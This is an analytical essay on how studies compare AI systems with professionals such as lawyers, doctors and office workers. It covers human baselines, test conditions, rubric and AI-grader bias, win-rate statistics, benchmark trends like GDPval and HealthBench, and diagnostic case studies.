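A study of the average professional should draw its tasks in proportion to how often they come up in practice, and perhaps to how much depends on them. It is easier to use exam questions, or jobs that come with everything needed to do them. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI on office work from 44 occupations, but left out tasks that require talking to other people or a lot of unwritten know-how. They concede that working out what the task is often takes effort in real life. These omissions probably favour AI, since few clients provide a complete brief.

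The mix of cases also matters. For *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google used AI to turn a medical reference work into written cases and gave 200 of them to nine primary care physicians. More than half the cases belonged in a hospital or with a specialist. The physicians' plans matched the recommendations in 61 percent of the cases suited to their own clinics, 30 percent of the specialist cases and 50.5 percent of cases overall. Using the overall figure as the benchmark for primary care physicians would understate how well they do their own job by about ten percentage points.

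Old test questions can also overstate how well AI performs. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. On multiple-choice questions from past years, the best of the three got 88 percent right. On the 50 questions of the 2025 exam, which the team had not seen, it got 74 percent, and the other two also did worse. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, but the team had also chosen its method because it did well on the old questions, and methods chosen that way tend to do worse on new ones.

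### Choosing the people

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4, a model now several generations old, had passed a simulated US bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law, with a score in the top 10 percent of test takers. This claim led to the best-known dispute over a human baseline. The exam's administrators publish no official percentiles. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found that the claim fitted a chart of people who sat the Illinois exam in February. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and they score much lower than July candidates. Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the comparison group.

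| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The bottom row follows from the one above it. On Martínez's estimates, about 31 percent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and GPT-4 beat 62 percent of them all. So of the 69 in every 100 who passed, it beat 31, which is 45 percent. (His abstract gives 48th, but his results and this arithmetic give 45th.)

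VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers behind the original estimate reject his conclusion. GPT-4's score of 298 is well above the pass mark of 270, so no percentile is needed to show that it passed. For the claim that it outperformed the average lawyer, the February group is plainly the wrong comparison, but the bottom row isn't quite right either. It leaves out everyone who failed once and qualified later. It also makes lawyers look slightly better than they are, because it keeps candidates who had a good day and drops those who had a bad one. Candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, and none of the four groups consists of practising lawyers.

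Researchers can also make the human baseline too strong for a claim about averages. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience and a record of promotion, who are probably better than most of their peers. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI with human experts at designing experiments. At least two experts try each task, and the best attempt is used as the baseline. If quality follows a bell curve, the better of two random attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, or at about the 71st percentile, and the best of three is at about the 80th. An AI could therefore be better than the average expert and still lose to this baseline.

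A strong baseline doesn't mislead readers if they know it is strong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human test and the AI's, and to justify summarising the human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the AI. A reader with these details could have spotted the February problem.

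### Setting the conditions

The effect of test conditions is clearest in a simple task unrelated to expert services. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 AI models the same questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67 percent right, and 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81 percent right, and only six of the same models beat them.

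Even the generous conditions limited people in some ways. On one set of questions about tiny details, participants never scored above 61 percent, although its creators had reported 99 percent for humans. The questions and answer formats were not identical, but Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size display. They also checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

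The conditions the AI works under matter as much. When Martínez gave GPT-4 the bar exam's multiple-choice questions with only a request to answer them, it got 71 percent right, which put it at the 48th percentile of those who passed. With worked examples and a carefully written prompt, it got 80 percent right and reached the 82nd percentile. An ordinary client is unlikely to write the second kind of prompt.

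The right conditions for a comparison depend on the claim being tested. To find out what each side can do at its best, researchers should give the professional time and reference books and give the AI a prompt written by an expert. To find out what clients would get, they should give the professional a normal working day and let clients type their own questions. A study that compares a hurried professional with an expertly prompted AI answers neither question, though its result may still provide some information about the AI.

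### Grading the work

Graders who know that a machine wrote an answer may mark it down, or up, so careful researchers hide the source. Removing names is not always enough. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that their graders may have guessed the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Martínez points out that when GPT-4's bar exam essays were first marked, the graders knew GPT-4 had written them. They also had no formal rubric (a list of points for scoring an answer) and relied on sample answers whose own marks were unknown. Independent lawyers later marked samples without knowing the source and gave scores at least as high, but they presumably had no rubric either.

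A rubric makes grading more consistent, but it can also bias scores toward longer answers. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of 20 worthwhile steps for a patient. A doctor who lists 8 of them and nothing else scores 40 percent. An AI that lists 40 steps, 16 of which are in the rubric, scores 80 percent. If graders took off half a point for each of the AI's 24 unnecessary steps, its score would fall to 20 percent, while the doctor's would stay at 40. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which is close to zero in many rubrics.

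In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician who blogs as allenlimd criticizes a 2026 paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, in which AI scored 89 percent on a set of management cases and doctors scored 34 percent. In the sample rubric, a scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food, and ordering useless tests loses almost no points. The doctors' scores also came from an earlier study. These problems make the 55-point gap hard to interpret, though they don't show that the doctors were better.

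Bergamaschi and colleagues raise the same problem about their own study. On a four-level scale, 50.5 percent of physicians' plans earned the top grade when they worked alone, and 70.0 percent did after they saw an AI's recommendation and revised their plans. Most of the marks they lost at first were for omissions, and few plans were dangerous. Physicians write short notes and spread tests over several visits, whereas an AI loses nothing by listing every test in the textbook. The grade hardly changed when the team padded or shortened a plan without changing its steps, so plans gain marks for extra steps rather than length.

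The same grader gave its top grade to 163 of the AI's own 200 plans, or 81.5 percent. That is 31 points above the physicians' initial 50.5 percent, but Bergamaschi and colleagues say explicitly that they did not test this comparison. The physicians' gain from 50.5 to 70.0 percent with AI is also uncertain, because each case went to only one physician and no control group took a second look without AI. Some of the improvement may come from the second look itself.

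The grader in that study was an AI, which is increasingly common because experts are slow and expensive. The team compared its ratings of the AI's plans with physicians' ratings, and the two agreed on 89 percent of the plans. But the physicians gave 158 of the 200 plans the top grade, so a grader that gave every plan the top grade would have agreed with them 79 percent of the time. The physicians had also seen an early version of the AI grader's rating before they gave their own.

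The Polish exam shows how far an AI grader's marks can differ from those of official examiners. In the written part, each of the three models had to draft a judgment from a set of facts. The official examiners gave the drafts 37, 30 and 8 marks out of 100, with a pass mark of 50, and would have disqualified all three for fundamental errors. Karp and colleagues then gave the drafts to GPT-4o, with criteria taken from the exam's official documents and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85.

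The examiners and GPT-4o gave fairly similar marks for language, but for the use of legal provisions the examiners gave every draft 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every draft 28. The examiners seem to have known that machines wrote the drafts, which may have made them stricter, but they also listed real errors, including citations of provisions that don't exist and a judgment dated before the appeal it decided. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be better judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a newer AI judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons of office work, or 72 percent, while the human graders in GDPval agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. With only 32 comparisons, though, the AI judge's true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 percent.

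An agreement rate also doesn't show which side the errors favor. If human graders' mistakes are unrelated, most of them cancel out over hundreds of tasks. But an AI judge that overrates fluent writing does so every time, so adding tasks won't remove the bias.

### What a win rate means

A win rate is the share of blind comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work to the professional's. It is easy to understand but says nothing directly about how much better the AI's work is. To get from one to the other, suppose that the quality of AI pieces and of human pieces both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation *s*, and that the AI's mean is higher by *d*. The difference between a random AI piece and a random human piece then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2 × *s*, because the variances add. The AI wins whenever this difference is above zero, so

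win rate = Φ(*d* / (√2 × *s*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A win rate of 83 percent requires *d* / (√2 × *s*) to be 0.954, which makes *d* about 1.35*s*. The AI's typical piece is then better than about 91 percent of human pieces.

These are pieces of work rather than professionals. If half the variance among human pieces comes from differences between professionals and half from variation within each professional's work, the professionals' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.71*s*. The AI's average would then be higher than that of about 97 percent of professionals.

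OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports the 83 percent figure for that model, since superseded, on GDPval. The figure counts "wins or ties", so it shows only that the AI lost 17 percent of the time. The table gives the lead it would imply for different numbers of ties, counting each tie as half a win.

| Ties per 100 comparisons | Wins | AI's lead | Percentile of human pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 1.35*s* | 91st |
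| 10 | 73 | 1.09*s* | 86th |
| 20 | 63 | 0.87*s* | 81st |
| 30 | 53 | 0.66*s* | 75th |

Counting ties as successes also raises the score for equal performance above 50 percent. If a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, an AI exactly as good as the professionals scores 60 percent. An AI that tied every time would score 100 percent despite being no better than the professionals.

Disagreement between graders has the opposite effect, because random mistakes pull any win rate towards 50 percent. Leaving ties aside, graders would agree 71 percent of the time if each independently picked the worse piece about 18 percent of the time. An AI whose work was really better in 90 percent of comparisons would then win only 76 percent of them.

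The more serious problem is that a win rate counts all losses equally. Suppose that in 100 contracts an AI does better than the lawyer in 83, saving the client $100 each time, and slightly worse in 16, costing the client $100 each time. In the last contract it omits a clause, and the client loses $50,000. The AI's win rate is 83 percent, but its clients are $43,300 worse off in total than if they had all gone to the lawyer. The bell-curve conversion doesn't account for this, because it assumes that very bad pieces are as rare for the AI as for the professional.

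### Showing that AI is no worse

People deciding whether to use a cheaper or faster service may only need to know that it isn't much worse. Statisticians check this with a non-inferiority test. Researchers first set a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one.

A study can find no significant difference between an AI and professionals without showing that they are equivalent, although people often confuse the two findings. In one experiment in the *Science* paper, allenlimd reports, an AI's first diagnosis was right for 81.6 percent of 76 emergency patients at admission, compared with 78.9 percent for the better of two physicians. He calls the AI and the physician equivalent. But treating the two sets of answers as independent gives an uncertainty of about 13 points either way, so the AI could have been 10 points worse or 15 points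 better.

The number of cases needed follows from the margin. Suppose that the AI and the professionals both succeed at rate *p*, and that each handles *n* cases. The observed difference between them has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In a one-sided test at the 2.5 percent level, the AI passes if this difference is at least 1.96 standard errors above the worst acceptable value, −*m*. When the two are really equal, the observed difference comes out above −0.84 standard errors 80 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing (80 percent power), the margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

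*n* = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*².

If the success rate is 90 percent and the margin is 5 points, a comparison needs about 565 cases per side, which a well-funded study could collect. If the rate of serious harm is 1 percent and the margin is 0.2 points, it needs about 38,850 cases per side, nearly 70 times as many.

When 1 percent of clients are seriously harmed, a margin of 0.2 percentage points already allows a fifth more people to be harmed. Keeping the 5-point margin would reduce the requirement to about 62 cases on each side, but it would accept an AI that seriously harmed almost 6 percent of its clients. For a harm that happens to one client in a thousand, a margin that allows a fifth more harm requires about 392,000 cases on each side.

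Researchers can compare how well AI and professionals usually perform far more easily than how often each does serious damage. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, physicians made a major error in 4 of 200 plans before seeing the AI's advice and in 2 afterwards, far too few to tell whether the advice made the plans safer. Even if an AI completed all 220 of the GDPval tasks that experts graded without a disaster, its true disaster rate could still be as high as about one in 75.

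Researchers can reduce the number of cases they need by deliberately choosing dangerous ones. If serious harm occurs in 10 percent of the chosen cases, a margin of one fifth of that rate is 2 percentage points, and about 3,500 cases each for the AI and the professionals are enough. The result then applies only to the dangers the researchers thought to include, and an AI may fail in ways that no professional would.

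## How fast AI is gaining, and how far the trend can be extended

A single comparison can show whether AI is ahead of professionals, but measuring how fast it is gaining on them requires giving the same test to successive AI systems and scoring professionals on the same scale. Few tests have been used this way. The two best known are GDPval, which covers office work, and HealthBench, which covers health questions. OpenAI created both and also sells some of the systems they test.

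### Office work since 2024

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of American GDP. They selected the mainly computer-based occupations with the largest total wages, up to five per sector. Experienced people in these occupations turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. The occupations include lawyers, accountants, pharmacists, nurse practitioners, concierges and order clerks, but not physicians.

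Graders from the same occupation make the blind comparisons. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so the published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Five tasks are far too few to show whether AI is catching up with lawyers in particular.

| OpenAI model | Released | GDPval score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
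| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

When the test came out in September 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which equalled or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the last figure in the table, along with 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The differences between companies therefore amount to several months of progress. In the spring of 2026, a client using Gemini got work that scored slightly below what OpenAI had offered the previous December.

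In 2025 the models did much worse when the output was plain text. Claude Opus 4.1 won 46 percent of comparisons on PDFs and 48 percent on slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, but even GPT-5, the best model on plain text, rarely won there. The Decoder suspects that neat layout swayed the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks also came from different occupations. Layout had some effect, since prompting the same GPT-5 model to check its work and formatting raised its win rate by 5 points. Some of the later gains may also have come from tidier documents, which would be of little use to a client deciding whether to sue.

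The scores also don't show whether serious mistakes are becoming rarer. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, and these experts rated roughly 3 percent of the failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is nearly 2 percent of all its tasks. The table OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 gives only the share of wins and ties, which could rise from 39 to 85 percent while the rate of catastrophic failures stayed the same.

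### Health questions

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests AI models on 5,000 conversations about health, using rubrics written by 262 physicians. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, which add points for things a good answer should include and subtract points for harmful or unhelpful content. An AI grader applies them, and the score is the share of the available points. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16 percent, GPT-4o 32 percent and o3 60 percent. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o.

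In the same study, physicians also saw answers written by AI and were asked to write better ones. They improved on the answers of models from September 2024, but not on those of models from April 2025. So *b*, what the professional adds to AI, fell from above zero to about zero in seven months. This result applies only to written answers graded with a rubric, and rubrics can favor AI's longer lists, but measurements of *b* at two dates are rare.

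OpenAI followed this in April 2026 with *HealthBench Professional*, a harder test built around clinicians' questions. Physicians scored 43.7 and the best AI system 59.0. OpenAI enriched the test with hard cases, so 43.7 doesn't measure how well an average physician answers an average question, and the 15-point gap isn't typical either. Hard cases lower both scores, but the gap grows if they are harder for physicians and shrinks if they are harder for AI.

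OpenAI wrote this test and also made the system that ranked first, which is a reason for caution, but its competitors' models do well on it too. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5, up from 49.5 for GPT-5.5. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 63.4 for the model of that name. That figure may be wrong, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company later corrected the model's HealthBench results after finding a misconfiguration. New models usually score higher, but the same September table gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 58.1, nearly three points below Claude Fable 5.

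OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a third comparison, which did not use rubric scores. Physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of successive models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the older models and the physicians, and found that it missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for missing information. This is again a company testing its own product, but it tested the model that free users of ChatGPT were getting, whereas most comparisons use the most expensive model.

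### Testing a trend on data that already exists

Forecasters can test a method on past results. They choose the measure first, fit a curve to only the early results, and check how well it predicts the later ones. A curve fitted to all the results at once nearly always looks convincing, because the forecaster chose it knowing those results.

The early GDPval figures and the 2026 ones may not measure the same thing. Patwardhan and colleagues call the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 win rates and define a win as work better than the professional's, whereas the 2026 figures count wins and ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the two measures separately. If the early figures leave out ties, the rise since 2025 is less steep than it looks. The calculation below assumes that the early figures include ties.

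The obvious curve to try is a straight line. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) described the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as "a clear linear trend". But a percentage cannot go above 100, and a rising straight line eventually must. A logistic curve avoids this by working with odds. If *p* is the score as a proportion, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the curve assumes that their logarithm rises steadily with time *t*:

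ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*,

where *a* is the starting level and *b* is now the speed of the rise. Equal periods then multiply the odds by the same factor. The score climbs fastest around 50 percent and flattens out as it approaches 100.

GPT-5's 39.0 percent corresponds to odds of 0.64 to 1 and GPT-5.2's 70.9 percent to odds of 2.44 to 1, so the odds grew 3.8-fold in four months. Another 3.8-fold increase would give odds of 9.3 to 1, or 90 percent, in April 2026. Extending the straight line would instead add another 31.9 points and give 103 percent.

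| Results used for the fit | Result to predict | Straight line | Logistic curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 46% | 49% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 53% | 59% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 103% | 90% | 84.9% |

The logistic curve is closer in every row, but in the first two rows both methods are badly wrong. Someone who trusted the trend in September 2025 would have expected AI to be roughly level with professionals the following April, when it was far ahead. Using Claude Opus 4.1's higher score would have helped only a little, since a straight line from GPT-4o through that score gives 66 percent for April. A logistic curve removes the impossible forecasts, but no curve fitted to two points can predict a change of pace. More points would at least show how much the results scatter around the curve,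 and so how wide the range of a forecast should be.

### When a test runs out

GDPval scores rose only slightly in the last months of the series, from 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 to 84.9 for GPT-5.5. This could mean that AI progress was slowing, or that scores were nearing the highest the test allows. On 220 tasks, a difference of 1.9 points may also just be chance. Graders' mistakes probably put the test's ceiling below 100 percent. At the error rate of about 18 percent worked out earlier, an AI whose work was better every time would win only about 82 percent of comparisons, leaving ties aside. Graders should make fewer mistakes as the difference in quality grows, so the ceiling isn't fixed, but 85 percent may already be close to it.

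Later results favor the second explanation. In July, OpenAI listed a different measure, GDPval-AA v2, for which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis adapted the GDPval tasks. It rates AI systems against one another with Elo ratings, as in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rating of 1,748 and GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,494. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 254 points means that the stronger side should come out ahead about 81 percent of the time:

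1 / (1 + 10^(−254/400)) = 0.81.

So within three months a new model was clearly better at this kind of work than one that already equalled or beat professionals 85 percent of the time. Scores on the old scale were too close to the maximum to reflect much of that improvement.

A different drawback of the new scale is that it no longer includes the human professional. Its Elo ratings have no upper limit and show which AI is ahead, but not how much better that AI is than a lawyer or an accountant. Ratings can also fall from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did better on several other tests. Astra took 24 turns per task and its predecessor took 45, so Astra may have rated lower because it did less work on each task.

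Medical tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, was the standard measure of medical AI for years. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a model from the company OpenEvidence got every question right in September 2026. Later models can't score higher, even if they know more.

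When AI masters a test, researchers write a harder one, and scores on the two tests can't be compared directly. In 2025 o3 scored 60 percent on HealthBench, and in 2026 the much newer GPT-5.5 scored 49.5 on HealthBench Professional. Putting both scores on one chart would make it look as if medical AI had got worse. Replacing tests can also exaggerate progress. If researchers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, the next models can score higher without being better, because some of the earlier failures were bad luck.

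Scores can also rise because developers aim at the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to a school teaching to the SAT. In 2025 OpenAI gave an experimental version of GPT-5 additional training to see whether its GDPval score would go up, and it did. Clients benefit if that training taught the model to write better contracts, but not if it taught the model what GDPval's graders like. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires trying the model on work its developers have not seen.

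Hong and colleagues tested AI models on work from their own jobs at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those newer models and four others, and none of the six met the standard for an employee. The 65 percent can't be subtracted from GDPval's 85 percent, because the first is a share of rubric points and the second is a win rate. But if GDPval represented ordinary work, an AI that usually beats professionals on it should be an acceptable employee at a small research group, and so far it isn't.

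GDPval's complete instructions are probably part of the explanation. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

### Time horizons

The trend that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR measures each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

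A time horizon has no ceiling, so it avoids the trouble with percentages. It also compares AI with people, because the length of a task is the time people take to do it. But most of the tasks are software, and the same rate might not apply to advice. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, which gives developers plenty of practice material with known answers, while a flaw in a will may not show up for thirty years. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty for advice. A consultation with a doctor lasts perhaps fifteen minutes, a horizon AI passed long ago, but it may still be hard because the patient leaves out the important symptom.

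The 50 percent success rate also matters, because being right half the time is not good enough for a doctor. A model can do three days' work at that rate and still be unreliable on short jobs. Suppose the odds of success fall with task length so that the horizon for 80 percent success is a fifth of the horizon for 50 percent. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent then has a 5.4-hour horizon at 80 percent. If the same curve holds further out, its horizon at 99 percent is only about 8 minutes. These figures are illustrative, and few tests contain enough tasks to check the far end of such a curve.

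But if the trend continues, requiring reliability only delays the point at which AI passes the average professional. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 8 minutes becomes an hour in less than eleven months, provided the curve keeps its shape. Someone who expects advice to lag far behind software has to argue that reliability improves more slowly than average performance, or that advice lacks something software has, such as quick and certain feedback. Both are plausible, but HealthBench scores also rose quickly, which is some evidence against a very long lag.

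### The record of forecasts

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks led to much of today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. If medical schools had taken his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their scans. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only of reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

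His forecast combined a claim about a task with a claim about a job. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scan to do, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, and cheaper reading can increase demand for scans. So even a correct forecast that AI will pass the average professional at a task is weak evidence of how many professionals there will be.

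More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress instead. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most and had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

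This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that AI is about to stall, especially one based on caution alone. It is weaker evidence about the next 18 months, because forecasters who underestimated one period of rapid progress may have since overcorrected. The review also scored countable things, such as mathematics results and company revenue. Neither the review nor the GDPval and HealthBench series covers how clients fare after acting on the advice, so forecasters have no trend in those outcomes to extend.

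## AI against doctors on prepared cases

Most comparisons between AI and doctors use prepared cases, which are either vignettes or the records of patients whom other doctors have treated. Researchers can give the same case to an AI and to many doctors and check both against a known diagnosis, without putting a patient at risk. But whoever prepared the case has already done part of a doctor's work, and the amount varies a lot between studies.

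### Published puzzles with the facts supplied

The hardest cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes accounts of puzzling patients along with an expert's reasoning and the final diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, the *Science* paper whose scoring allenlimd criticized, tested o1-preview on 143 of these cases (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI released the model in September 2024. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3 percent of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52 percent. It did better than doctors on 101 cases that they had tried in an earlier study.

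The model might have seen some of these cases in training. It scored 73.5 percent on cases published after its training data ended and 79.8 percent on earlier ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But judging by the percentages, there were only about 34 newer cases, too few to rule out a drop of 20 points.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, on 377 of the journal's cases. The model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of them and in its top ten in 84 percent, and outperformed 20 internists (specialists in adult medicine) who tried a subset. The paper warns that such cases are "highly curated and information dense" because their purpose is to teach.

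Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview several smaller sets of written cases that doctors had answered in earlier studies.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | Doctors without AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the reasoning | 20, in four stages each | perfect in 78 of 80 | perfect in 28 of 80 | yes |
| Listing the diagnoses too dangerous to miss | 18 | median 92% of them | similar | no |
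| Planning the next steps in care | 5 | median 89% | median 34% | yes |
| Diagnosing cases never made public | 6 | median 97% | median 74% | no |

The paper's abstract says that the model outperformed doctors in all experiments, but two rows of this table don't clearly support that. The gap on the never-published cases is large, but six cases are too few to distinguish it from chance. The model had no clear advantage on dangerous diagnoses, which matters more because missing one can kill the patient.

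Another experiment compared the model with 553 clinicians who had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The model was much more accurate in a case of suspected heart disease. The clinicians' estimates also varied far more than the model's, and a patient has no way to tell which clinician's estimate to trust.

### Making the AI ask for the facts

Giving an AI a complete case doesn't test whether it would have obtained the facts by itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, tests this with 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or doctor saw only the opening two or three sentences of each case and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the case file and released a finding only in response to a specific request. If the file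 lacked a result, this model invented one that fitted the case, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the request was off track.

Nori and colleagues also tracked the cost of each case. A visit cost $300 regardless of how many questions it included, and ended when the AI or doctor ordered a test. They took test prices from a large American health system's 2023 list. If costs weren't tracked, an AI could raise its score by ordering every available test.

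Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has an existing model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the current favorite, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's output for errors. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

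For comparison, 21 American and British doctors tried the 56 most recent cases through the same text interface. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, partly because a search might have turned up the published answer. They had no time limit and spent about 12 minutes on each case.

| | Right diagnosis | Average bill per case |
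|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO (o3) with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO (o3) without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO (o3), several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 alone was already about four times as accurate as the doctors, so the panel mainly saved money. With a budget, it matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. In Microsoft's announcement of the system, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that it was right up to 85 percent of the time and more cost-effective than physicians. The version that scored 85.5 percent cost 2.4 times as much per patient as the doctors and was cheaper only per correct diagnosis, at about $8,400 against $14,900.

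Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test took away the resources doctors normally rely on and included only 21 doctors. The small sample is not a serious problem here, because the best of the 21 got only 41 percent right, and bad luck in recruitment is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The lack of resources did matter, as the peer-reviewed version of the study showed when it appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026 (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). Park (2026), in the Korean article *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), reports the new figures as 83 percent for MAI-DxO, 22 percent for doctors without references and 36 percent for doctors with textbooks and web search. References therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the doctors and MAI-DxO.

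The test also used generalists for diseases that call for specialists, an objection that Park attributes to TechCrunch. A generalist who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist, but in this test an unfinished diagnosis counted as a failure. Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could master all these cases, and ask whether the fair comparison is with a hospital team. MAI-DxO has clearly outperformed generalists working alone, but nobody has tested it against a team.

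The new version also includes records of emergency admissions. Park reports that MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on these and doctors scored 47 percent. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the system's gains in emergencies as limited and its results as heavily dependent on the underlying model. The two accounts are consistent if Begeek means gains over the underlying model rather than over doctors.

None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the original test could not measure false alarms. For example, an AI might detect every case of a rare disease that affects 1 in 1,000 tired patients, but also suspect it in 2 percent of the others. It would send about 20 people for needless tests for each one it helped, yet it could still score 100 percent on the journal's cases.

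### One case, as the AI and a ward doctor meet it

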